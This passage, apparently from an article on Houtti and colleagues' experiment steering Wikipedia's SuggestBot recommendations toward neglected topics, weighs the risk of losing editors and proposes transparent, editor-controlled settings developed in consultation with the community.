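If steering drove away even a handful of regular contributors, Wikipedia could lose more work than it gained, including some of the work on neglected subjects that people tend to take up as they gain experience. Editors took up 57 of the suggestions in the women's treatment group, which comes to roughly 100 edits over four months at the experiment's average of about two edits each. Even the least active editors in the team's 2021 sample made about 100 edits in a year. A proper test would randomly assign editors to different mixes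 of suggestions and compare how many were still active a year later, whether or not they had acted on any suggestion.

Houtti and colleagues do not expect recommendations alone to close the gaps. They think the benefits will level off as suggestions move further from what current editors know, and that Wikipedia will need a more varied group of editors in the long run. For now, they advise changing Wikipedia's recommenders only in careful consultation with the editors affected, which they could not do for their own experiment without compromising it. They also think the changes should probably be options that people can control, not "hidden algorithmic tweaks".

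On SuggestBot, this could be a visible setting for the share of suggestions from outside an editor's usual subjects, with a choice of which gaps to work on. An editor who wanted only familiar articles could set it to zero. Many people would probably never change the setting, so the consultation would need to cover its default value as well as whether to offer it.
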